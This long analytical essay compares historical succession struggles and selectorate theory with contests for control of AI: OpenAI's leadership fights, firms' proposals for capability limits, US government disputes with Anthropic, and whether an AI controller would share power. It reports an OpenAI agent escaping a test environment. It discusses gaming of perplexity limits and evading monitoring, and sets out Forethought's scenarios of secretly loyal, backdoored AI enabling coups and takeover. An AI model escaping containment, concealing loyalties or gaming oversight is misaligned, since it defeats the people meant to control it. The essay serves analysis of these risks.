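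Suppose a ruler has 10 million coins to spend. He can hand them to his supporters or build a water supply that is worth 20 coins to each person in the country. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them 100,000 coins, and none of them would rather have the water. If he needs a million, he can give each only 10 coins, so they would all prefer the water. The two policies are equally good for him at 500,000 supporters, and above that number he does better by building the water supply, even if he doesn't care about anybody's health.

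Most rulers provide some of each. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, use a model in which each extra unit of either kind of good is worth less than the one before. The number of supporters, W, acts as the price of private goods, because a ruler who gives one supporter an extra coin has to give it to all of them. Let p be the price of a unit of public goods. If the budget is fixed and people value each good by the square root of its amount, as in their model, the best share to spend on private goods is

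p/(p + W)

If p is 10,000 coins, a ruler with 100 supporters spends 99 per cent of the budget on private goods, and a ruler with a million supporters spends 1 per cent.

The ruler may not have to spend the whole budget on supporters. A supporter who deserts to a challenger may be replaced once the challenger takes power. If the selectorate is large and the coalition small, replacement is very likely, so supporters will stay for less than the challenger promises and the ruler keeps the difference.

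A ruler's character matters most in how he uses this surplus. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, notes that an autocrat may spend it on good works if he wants to. He gives Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping as examples, but thinks that few autocrats are so inclined and that most of those who are, such as Mao, have bad ideas about how to help. He also expects autocrats to behave best in their first year or two, because they are in the most danger then and can safely show what they are really like only afterwards. Taizong's later years fit this pattern to some extent, but Augustus behaved better later in his rule than at the start.

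### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Bueno de Mesquita's best example is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium from 1865 until he died in 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also ruled the Congo, which The New York Review of Books describes as his personal property. As king of Belgium he had more power than most constitutional monarchs and twice removed cabinets whose policies he disliked, but he could not govern without parliament and broad public support. Living conditions in Belgium improved during his reign.

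In the Congo, Leopold needed only a small group of officials, soldiers and business partners. They forced people to gather rubber and enforced quotas by taking hostages, burning villages, and killing or mutilating people. Estimates of the death toll run into the millions, though nobody took a census at the time. Leopold gave up the Congo only when foreign opinion and the Belgian parliament forced him to.

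Bueno de Mesquita calls this a nearly perfect natural experiment. *Dateline Congo*, his popular account, describes Leopold as a "Builder King" in Belgium and a "Monster" in the Congo, and attributes the difference to how many people he had to please in each country. To test the obvious alternative explanation, racism, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, the Congolese dictator who took power in 1965. Mobutu also relied on a small coalition, and he looted the country although he was of the same race as his subjects.

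The comparison between Belgium and the Congo is less clean than this suggests. Ministers and parliament set much of Belgium's policy, so the improvements there may be weak evidence about Leopold. The Congo was also thousands of miles from the Belgians who might have objected, and Leopold never went there. Mobutu's rule shows that a dictator can rob the Congo without racism, but Leopold's rule was far deadlier, and racism may well explain part of the difference.

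The comparison does show how much a ruler's conduct can depend on his constraints. Neither a selection effect nor a transformation effect can explain why Leopold behaved so differently in Belgium and the Congo at the same time. Belgians who judged him by his behaviour at home would have had little idea what he would do without a parliament.

### Objections to selectorate theory

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that the theory's statistical tests suffer from omitted variable bias, meaning they leave out something that affects the outcome and tends to occur together with the supposed cause. Countries where rulers need many supporters usually also have free elections, independent courts and a free press. A test that omits these institutions may attribute their effects to coalition size. The objection is serious because the theory's most distinctive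 claim is that coalition size explains most of the benefits people attribute to democracy.

The theory also treats the ruler's inner circle as permanent. Zeilberger (2024), in *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, points out that Stalin, Mao and many others purged theirs. If supporters are as likely to lose their places under the ruler as under a challenger, they have no reason to accept less from the ruler, so he has to match the challenger's best offer and can keep nothing. In Zeilberger's example, with 10,000 people and 300 supporters, a ruler with a permanent inner circle can keep about 23 per cent of the revenue. This figure comes from solving the equations with the stated numbers, because the published amounts don't add up. A ruler who frightens his supporters may therefore have to pay them more, unless they are too frightened to conspire.

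Some dictators with small coalitions have provided a great deal for the public. South Korea and Taiwan built good schools and grew quickly under authoritarian rule, and Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, consider how the theory applies to such states. In later work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments facing a threat of revolution tended to cut public goods if they had oil money or foreign aid, and to increase them if they did not, because a government without such income needs productive workers to tax. This can be only part of the explanation for South Korea and Taiwan, which had almost no oil but had received a lot of American aid.

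A large coalition also does not protect people outside it if the ruler can harm them without harming his supporters. Belgian voters got better living conditions, and for more than twenty years most of them tolerated what their king was doing in the Congo.

### What victors gave away

Augustus and Taizong were both generous, and it is usually easy to see why:

| Victor | What he gave | To whom | Likely reason |
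|---|---|---|---|
| Octavian, from 41 BC | Farms taken from Italian towns | Tens of thousands of veterans | They had fought for him and might have followed Antony instead |
| Augustus, 30 and 14 BC | Land that he bought for 860 million sesterces | Retired soldiers | To keep the army loyal without robbing landowners |
| Augustus, from 29 BC | Cash and extra grain | 200,000 or more men in Rome | Hungry crowds rioted |
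| Taizong, 626 | Titles and the income from land | Men who had helped him take the throne | They expected a reward and knew how to stage a coup |
| Taizong, 626 | Pardons and offices | His dead brothers' followers | Some were still armed, and he needed able officials |

The figures for Augustus come from his own inscription, which is not impartial, but the gifts were too public for him to have invented them. They resemble the cash that Roman soldiers expected from every new emperor, but were on a much larger scale. In 41 BC Octavian gave his veterans land confiscated from Italian farmers, and a farmer in Virgil's *Eclogues* laments that a soldier has taken his land. Augustus could afford to pay for land later because he had conquered Egypt.

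We can't infer much about character from these gifts, since a selfish ruler would have had good reason to make them. We would learn more from a secure ruler who gave something he valued to people who could neither help nor harm him. There are very few clear examples, partly because hardly any ruler has been that secure. Rulers have always needed people to fight, work and collect taxes for them, and some writers expect AI to end that dependence.

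A few cases come close. When earthquakes struck the province of Asia, in what is now western Turkey, Augustus paid its taxes for a year out of his own money. The people there had no army and posed no danger to him. But he could easily afford the payment, and it was good publicity.

In 632 Taizong let 390 condemned prisoners go home to see their families on condition that they return the following autumn to die. All of them came back, and he pardoned them. The eleventh-century historian Ouyang Xiu suspected that the emperor had released the prisoners because he expected them to return, and that they had returned because they expected a pardon.

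Leopold gave many of his estates and buildings to the Belgian state in 1900 because he wanted to stop his daughters, who had married foreign princes, from dividing the property. One condition was that his successors could use some of the estates and buildings. Some of the money he spent on building in Belgium had come from forced labour in the Congo.

The Roman general Sulla gave up power when nobody could force him to. He was one of the most ruthless victors, having won a civil war in 82 BC and invented the proscriptions that Octavian later copied. Within about three years he resigned as dictator and retired to the country. He kept his fortune and was still fairly safe, because he had settled tens of thousands of his veterans on confiscated land in Italy, which they would lose if his enemies returned to power.

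## How closely does a race for control of AI resemble a succession struggle?

The phrase "AI race" covers at least four contests. Firms compete to build the most capable systems. Founders, executives and directors compete for control of each firm. States compete for the strongest AI industry and the military advantages that come with it. A government and the firms under it may also struggle over who decides how the systems are used.

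The part of the AI race that most resembles a succession struggle is the contest for control within a firm. It has a definite office, a few contenders who know one another well, and supporters who can change sides. The closest historical case is the struggle to replace Lenin, which the contenders also fought mainly through committees and appointments. But the winner gets control of a company, which is comparable to a throne only if the company also beats its competitors and no government takes its systems away.

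### Control of OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders included Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. By 2017 they thought they needed far more money than donors would give, so they discussed setting up a for-profit company. Their emails from these talks became public through Musk's later lawsuit.

Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. In September 2017 Sutskever replied for himself and Brockman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind laboratory, might create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever shared that fear, but thought it would be a bad idea to put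 Musk in a position to become a dictator instead. In the same message he told Altman that he didn't understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk broke off the talks and left the board in early 2018, and Altman became chief executive the next year.

This evidence is better than what we have for most Ottoman princes, because these men were writing before anyone knew who would win. But they were also bargaining, so each had some reason to make the others' demands sound sinister. Musk asked most openly for control and lost, partly because his colleagues took the request seriously. They had doubts about Altman as well, but he still got the post.

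The next contest came in November 2023, when four of OpenAI's six directors, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, offered to hire both men and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

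Helen Toner, one of those directors, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. OpenAI's new chairman responded by citing a review in which a law firm found that trust had broken down but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board had commissioned the review, and OpenAI published only a summary.

Like Hua Guofeng in China, the directors had formal authority but lost to a man with more support among the people who mattered. If Toner is right, Altman kept that support despite his deceptions, but if the review is right, the staff protected a capable leader from a hasty board. The employees' letter is weak evidence of what they thought of his character, because the crisis also endangered a planned sale of their shares.

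Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He had given it $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it, and was now trying to weaken a competitor. Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion into OpenAI's nonprofit foundation (Ruwitch, 2026).

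On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. According to Fortune (2026), the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whose account of 2017 is right. DW reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because whether Musk had missed the deadline was a question of fact.

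### Rivals who propose limits

In November 2026 the leaders of two competing AI firms offered to slow down together, which contenders for a throne seldom did. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a firm would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that cautious firms need shared rules to avoid falling behind. It said it had temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment. However, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than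 people AI can get* that the post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that firms obeyed it, or what would happen to a firm that didn't.

OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this earlier in November and published OpenAI's scores. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he acknowledged that the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

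Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but he thought perplexity had three serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining, when it is trained on huge amounts of text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 did almost equally well on perplexity, but Anthropic scored their overall ability at 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 did better on perplexity than o3 but scored 137 overall against o3's 149. A limit based on pretraining would therefore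 have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that a firm could easily make its perplexity look worse without weakening the model. He expected a limit on pretraining to push firms towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

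His objection about cheating matters most for selection. If a firm can secretly break a limit, the limit holds back only the firms that obey it, and a less scrupulous competitor gains. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also thought that firms could game the measure, but concluded that such a limit would be better than none. The choice of measure could also favour one firm. Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit, as Davidmanheim (2026) explained in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Both firms therefore have a stake in how the industry measures progress, whatever they sincerely believe about safety.

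On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and said that the company would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). A delay that reduces a firm's lead is better evidence of restraint than a statement of principle, but these delays were short, and each company set its own.

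Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading firm adopts responsible practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic is still racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to race too. Both could be right, because a firm may improve its competitors' conduct and also speed them up.

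### Governments, firms and foreign rivals

The US government has shown that it can restrain a leading AI firm. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Earlier in June, a presidential order had asked firms to give the government early access to top models, but the framework was voluntary and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI limited the first release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how the government uses this power.

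In a separate dispute, Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

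This struggle was over who sets the rules for using AI, not over the presidency or Altman's or Amodei's job. The company could also sue the government and win one of its cases, which no disgraced Bolshevik could have done. Still, whoever wins such disputes will have more say over what the most capable systems do.

The contest between states least resembles a succession struggle, because the United States and China each already have a ruler, and the loser of an AI race would not necessarily lose office. The American government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Amodei supports tighter chip controls and argues that they, together with America's existing lead, leave room for reasonable precautions at home. If he is right, fear of China is a weaker excuse for haste than many people in the industry suggest.

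### The contests compared

| Contest | Prize | Contenders | What losers suffer | Legal limits | Whose support is needed | Does it recur? | Is victory final? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman princes, to 1603 | Existing throne | Up to four grown brothers, born to it | Usually death | Custom allowed fratricide | Household troops, courtiers | In many reigns | Usually, once the brothers were dead |
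| Roman generals | Existing throne | Commanders, later of almost any birth | Usually death | Very weak | Legions, then the Senate | Often, especially after 235 | Rarely |
| Bolsheviks, 1922–29 | Leadership, though no single office carried it | Five party leaders | Demotion, expulsion, exile; death years later | Party rules, which leaders bent | Committees, local secretaries | After each leader | For Stalin, yes |
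| Between AI firms | A lead; sole control would be new | A handful of companies | Lost income and staff, perhaps closure | Ordinary law, few rules specific to AI | Investors, staff, customers, chip suppliers | With each generation of models | Not so far |
| Within an AI firm | Existing post or control of the board | A few founders, executives and directors | A lost post; most keep their wealth | Company law and courts | Directors, staff, investors | Irregularly | No |
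| Between states | A lead; world dominance would be new | Mainly the US and China | Less security and influence; at worst, war | Weak international law | Officials, firms, allies | Continuously | Not so far |
| Government and firms | Power to set terms of use | One government, a few firms | Firms lose contracts or sales; governments lose cases | Constitution, statutes and courts | Judges, officials, voters, staff | With each dispute | No |

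The losers of contests inside AI firms have done well. Several people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and Sutskever started another in 2024. They are more like the defeated Venezuelan generals who came back to fight again than like Ottoman princes. A contender who can lose and still prosper has less reason to do terrible things to win. But rivals who return also prolong the contest, and each new firm adds a contender to the race between firms.

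Courts and police take away most of the advantage of being willing to kill. They do much less to stop people from breaking promises, misleading a board or hiring away a competitor's best researchers. If a race for control of AI favours ruthlessness, it probably favours people who can deceive without breaking the law, or at least without anyone proving it in time. Strong laws also let rivals use lawsuits to hurt each other, and the side with more money can keep a suit going for years.

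Control of AI is a new kind of prize, which affects who competes for it. Everyone knew what a Roman emperor was, so a general who rebelled was plainly seeking supreme power. People have joined AI firms for money, for scientific interest or, as OpenAI's founders said of themselves, because they thought the technology would be safer in their hands than in someone else's. Fear of a worse winner can bring scrupulous people into the race, so entering it is weaker evidence of character than rebelling was in Rome. Once in the race, they can also use that fear to justify almost anything, because a contender who believes that his rival would be a dictator may think that losing is the greater wrong.

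The need for support probably restrains contenders inside firms more than it did in Rome. Skilled researchers can easily leave for a competitor, whereas a deserting legionary risked execution. In 2023 OpenAI's employees decided the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal by threatening to leave. A leader who employees thought was cruel or dishonest to them would risk losing their support, though they might tolerate a good deal of harm to outsiders if their shares were rising.

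Contests that recur also give people a reason to keep their word. Suppose that breaking a promise gains a contender G now, but loses him L in every later round because people no longer trust him. If the chance of another round is always q, the expected loss is

L × q/(1 − q)

When q is 0.9, breaking the promise is worthwhile only if G is more than nine times L, but when q is 0.5, G only has to be greater than L. So a firm that expects many more generations of competing models has good reason to protect its reputation, while one that believes the next model will decide the race has much less reason to, even if that belief is wrong.

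Contests between firms and between states also select organisations rather than people. If the United States gained a decisive lead in AI, the person in charge would be whoever was president at the time. Any selection for ruthlessness would have happened earlier, in the elections or party struggles that brought the president to office. The head of a winning firm would owe his position more to the race itself, but he might also have inherited a lead from a predecessor or taken over just before a breakthrough. Such luck weakens the link between a leader's character and victory.

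### How a commercial race could become a contest for power

Beating other firms does not give anyone control of a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could let the winner gain that control. All three require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as cyber offence, weapons design and strategy.

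AI systems could be openly loyal to the head of an institution. In one scenario, a government buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a foreign power, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and his orders but never settle which comes first, so some of the robots would obey an illegal order. A president could similarly use loyal AI systems to replace civil servants who might refuse to cooperate.

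AI could also be secretly loyal to one person. A chief executive might replace his engineers with obedient AI systems, then order them to make the next generation loyal to him while appearing to serve everyone. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors. If the army bought later versions, he could use them to stage a coup, and no human employee would have known enough to warn anybody. Researchers have already trained models that hide a behaviour until they encounter a trigger. These experiments show that the basic idea is feasible, although making a loyalty survive several generations of training and a military's tests would be much harder.

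A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves. The head of a firm might restrict access, citing security, then use the systems to design weapons, hack military robots or plan a political campaign. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a firm could run millions or billions of copies, if the systems were as efficient as human brains. The plotters might not need to defeat the whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out.

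These methods could be combined, and they would change what kind of person could win. The Mughal prince Kam Bakhsh lost his army after torturing his own officers, and Maximinus's hungry soldiers murdered him. Machine soldiers would not desert for such reasons. A coup leader could even replace his human allies afterwards, which, as in the coalition models, gives them a reason not to help him. But their reluctance would not stop him if he needs no human allies, and they may not be reluctant if they don't know whom the machines obey. Cruelty and treachery would then harm a contender's chances far less than they did in any of the historical cases.

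The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic involves an early form of both kinds of loyalty. A government that accepts no limits on its use of AI could one day turn it against its own citizens, and a supplier that can influence the models an army relies on could threaten the government. There is no evidence that either side was planning to do so, but a rule that addressed only one of these dangers would make the other worse.

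Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that firms check their models for secret loyalties, give several outside parties access to their best systems and apply security rules to senior executives as well as staff. A determined leader might remove some of these protections on his way to power. But Forethought thinks many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity, so the protections could help by preventing such opportunities.

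Power could also become concentrated without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional scenario in which the US government fears that China will catch up and puts all American AI development under one council. A company called Apex supplies the council's AI advisers, which slant risk assessments and recommendations slightly in Apex's favour until its executives effectively make the important decisions. Most people don't notice that a contest is taking place. This route would reward patience and concealment, much as the Bolshevik committees did.

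The profile also raises the more general concern that AI could let a small group carry out very large projects without persuading many people to take part. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would also have less need for healthy, educated workers to tax.

### Why no such contest may come

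The comparison is doubtful partly because no firm may ever get far enough ahead to take control. 80,000 Hours notes that AI-driven progress could fizzle out, letting slower firms catch up, and that more firms could compete if the cost of training the best models mattered less. Commercial competition also gives ordinary customers access to capable models.

But how much a short lead matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose one firm is three months ahead of the next. If capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable. Larsen and colleagues say that OpenAI's published scores show a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Progress may never be fast enough to make a three-month lead decisive, but it is not very reassuring that other firms soon closed past leads of a few months.

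Another reason for doubt is that states have armies and firms do not. What happened in June 2026 supports this doubt, since Anthropic withdrew its most advanced models when the Commerce Department required it to. The government would presumably respond faster to a chief executive who began building weapons. 80,000 Hours itself points out that powerful people will fight to keep their power, that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that seizing one institution is far from controlling everything. As of December 2026, no major army has replaced its soldiers with AI, so nobody could yet take over a country by controlling its machines alone.

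This argument applies much better to chief executives than to presidents and generals. If the state keeps control of force, the people who direct that force become the most dangerous contenders, and a government that forces its AI firms to obey gives them more power. They would then be competing for an existing office with coercive power, which is closer to the Roman struggles than anything that has happened at OpenAI.

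Finally, several AI systems might keep one another in check. OpenAI argues similarly in its post that commercial competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. If one firm's systems tried to hack an army, another's might detect the attempt, and officials who distrusted one supplier could consult a second. Forethought agrees that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, but sees a serious risk even with several similar firms, because a head of state could demand loyal systems from all of them. A balance between countries would do even less to protect people from their own leaders, since China's AI might stop an American president from dominating the world without protecting Americans from him.

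## Would the winner of an AI race be less likely to share?

Past rulers shared mainly with people who could have helped to overthrow them. If AI systems did the work and fighting for the winner of an AI race, there might be no such people, and everyone else would get only what the winner chose to give. The winner could therefore share less than earlier victors did without being unusually ruthless. How much the winner shared would depend heavily on what sort of person they were, and on whether complete security made them better or worse.

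### The case for pessimism

Tom Davidson made the pessimistic case in a Forethought research note that mainly compares takeover by a person with takeover by AI. He argued that people willing to seize power are probably less kind than most. Advanced AI could also free such a person from needing anyone's cooperation, as in the coup scenarios, so nothing would force them to treat others well.

In a Forethought note that he called rough, Davidson leaned towards thinking that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by a human, partly because developers train AI systems to be kind, whereas evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. He worried especially about sadism and revenge, which he thought were more likely to motivate a human ruler than an AI system. Several readers disputed the comparison because an AI system that had escaped human control might have almost any goal.

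Seizing power and being unkind are less closely linked than they first appear. Davidson thought that whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect law, property and other people's freedom than on what they want for the world, correcting his initial idea that a person's values must be bad enough to cross some threshold. A selfish person may be too law-abiding to stage a coup, and an idealist may stage one for everybody's good. But the idealist is not necessarily safer, as Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he had any power.

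### Callous people in powerful positions

Psychologists group narcissism, Machiavellianism, psychopathy and sadism (enjoyment of other people's suffering) as "dark traits". Everyone has them to some degree, so any count of dark personalities depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples containing 11,497 adults and estimated that about 4.5 per cent were psychopathic. The estimate fell to 1.2 per cent with a stricter checklist that gives more weight to crime, and rose to 12.9 per cent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives.

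Milder ill will is much more common. In survey data from more than 37,000 people, which Moshagen and colleagues published in 2024, nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 21 per cent said they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would get two. Ticking a box has no consequences, and wanting to hurt a few enemies is different from wanting to hurt everybody, but a controller with a few enemies could do terrible things to them.

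People with dark traits also seem to want power more. Houston (2019) found this for all four traits. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave candidates for German state parliaments a short self-rating questionnaire about such traits. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale. This is a large gap, though students are mostly younger and few have ever sought office.

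People who want power don't always get it, and psychopathy also makes people more likely to end up in prison or homeless. Babiak and colleagues (2010) found that psychopathic people in companies managed others badly and got poor reviews from subordinates, but communicated well and sometimes impressed their superiors. If that is typical, psychopathic people should do worst where they depend on subordinates, and AI could remove that disadvantage by replacing those subordinates. None of these studies measured the people who run AI firms.

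### The debate between cousin_it and Seth Herd

In their 2026 debate, cousin_it and Seth Herd argued about what would happen if one person or a few people commanded an obedient superintelligence. They revised their statements in response to each other about ten times over a month. Both would prefer that nobody build such a system, or that it act morally instead of obeying anyone.

cousin_it thinks that rulers generally treat people worse when the difference in power is greater, and gives Leopold II's treatment of the Congolese as an example. Leopold wanted their labour, which a controller with AI would not need. But cousin_it points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans either, and that this did not protect them. Even a controller with wealth to spare might prefer to create new creatures, or to keep some people and discard the rest.

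A well-meaning controller could still force a religion or ideology on everyone. cousin_it doubts that a wise AI adviser would prevent this, because rulers like advisers who agree with them and would demand the same of AI. cousin_it cites a recent example, the American government's refusal to accept Anthropic's limits on the use of its models. An adviser that always agreed could also let the controller drift into a private world where other people seemed less and less real.

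Herd expects secure power to improve most people, though he grants that competition for power favours bad people and makes them worse. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and do harm mainly because they are afraid, greedy or misinformed. In his view, a controller with an honest superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, could have almost anything without taking it from anyone, and could learn the truth by asking. Over decades or centuries he would also hear criticism and think about it.

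In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd supports this with historical cases in which rulers did harm without wanting to. He says Russian nobles exploited their serfs for income and were seldom sadistic, but this example deserves little weight because, by his own account, everything he knows about serfdom came from asking AI models. In another case, a Soviet official promised Khrushchev that his region would triple its meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Better information would not have prevented every disaster, since Stalin persisted with collective farms despite the famine.

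Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99 per cent and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1–10 per cent. Together these leave almost no probability for a controller who is indifferent and lets people stay poor. Herd thinks a dull or mediocre future would not last, because the ruler would eventually want something better, but he offers little evidence for this. He stresses that all his numbers are very uncertain. Even on his figures, there could be a one in ten chance of a horrible ruler, who might never lose power.

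Herd thinks concentrated control may be less dangerous than giving everyone AI that can invent weapons, since the most vicious person might strike first and only constant surveillance could prevent it. cousin_it expects defences to improve too, so that one person's AI could cure a virus that another's had designed. They disagree partly about how good the defences have to be. A single cheap, devastating and unstoppable weapon would be enough to prove Herd right about the danger.

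### Would comfort make a ruler better?

Some readers doubted that an easy life leads to moral growth. One compared the controller to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty he did not choose. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and a superintelligence could fix the problem or provide endless distractions. The controller might also ask the AI to alter his mind in a way that made him less likely to reconsider.

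Herd replied that nobody's values need to change. If a ruler cares about other people's happiness even slightly more than he wants them to suffer, he can tell the AI to make their lives better. This argument is easier to defend than the claim that power improves people, but it makes the outcome depend much more on who wins, because it doesn't apply to a winner who starts out with more malice than goodwill.

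Another reader thought Herd was making excuses for powerful people, and argued that evil is the willingness to hurt others for a small gain, not hurting them for no reason. Herd answered that a controller who could produce almost anything would not need profit. But AI cannot produce everything a ruler might want. Revenge requires a particular victim, and a ruler who wants real people to admire or obey him may force them to. Herd expects forced admiration to lose its appeal, though many dictators have demanded it for decades.

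Herd also admits in a footnote that leaders may tell their AI to flatter them. This weakens his argument considerably, because he relies on an honest adviser to correct the ruler's mistakes.

### What experiments and history can tell us

Experiments give some support to Herd's view that insecurity brings out the worst in leaders. In Barclay and Benard's *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013), groups of three played a game for money. One player received more than the others each round but could lose that position. Everyone could pay into a common fund that protected the group's earnings, and could also pay to exaggerate the danger of losing them. Privileged players exaggerated more, which led the others to contribute money they might otherwise have used to compete for the position. Players were more deceptive when they had to compete for the position than when they merely held it. Barclay and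 Benard also note that despots have tended to start conflicts abroad as a distraction when their hold on power was weak, but not when it was strong.

Physical reactions also support this. *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* measured how people's hearts and blood vessels responded while they worked in pairs. Those with power over their partner showed more signs of feeling threatened when they could lose that power.

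There is less evidence that power itself makes people kinder or crueller. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) pooled 106 results covering 14,871 people and found that a temporary sense of power had no significant overall effect on helping others. The effect varied with how visible the helping was, so reputation may matter. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes a review of more than 400 studies that linked power to both more helping and more aggression. The review's lead author, Tyler Sabey, says power strengthens tendencies people already have.

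Personality may matter more than position. *Cheating at the Top* found that a dominant personality explained dishonesty more consistently than having power did. Some evidence about generosity is also encouraging. *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025) found that, in a sample of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more in an anonymous game. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* that people of higher social class were slightly more generous or cooperative. But the experiments involved small stakes and brief, modest power, and participants knew they would soon return to ordinary life, which someone who controlled AI might never have to do.

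History cannot settle Herd's claim, because no past ruler was fully secure. Augustus and Taizong became milder, as Herd would expect, but they still needed armies and worried about who would succeed them. Stalin's later killings are harder for Herd to explain, unless Stalin still felt insecure. If he did, a controller of AI might have to feel safe, as well as be safe, to become milder, and someone who has spent years watching for betrayal may never feel safe.

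The past is not a much better guide to whether cousin_it is right. Leopold wanted rubber and American settlers wanted land, but a controller with enormous wealth might not need to take either from anyone. However, past generosity isn't reassuring, because the rulers who shared needed soldiers and taxpayers. Modern states support many people who neither fight nor work, such as the very old, but most of them can vote or have relatives who can.

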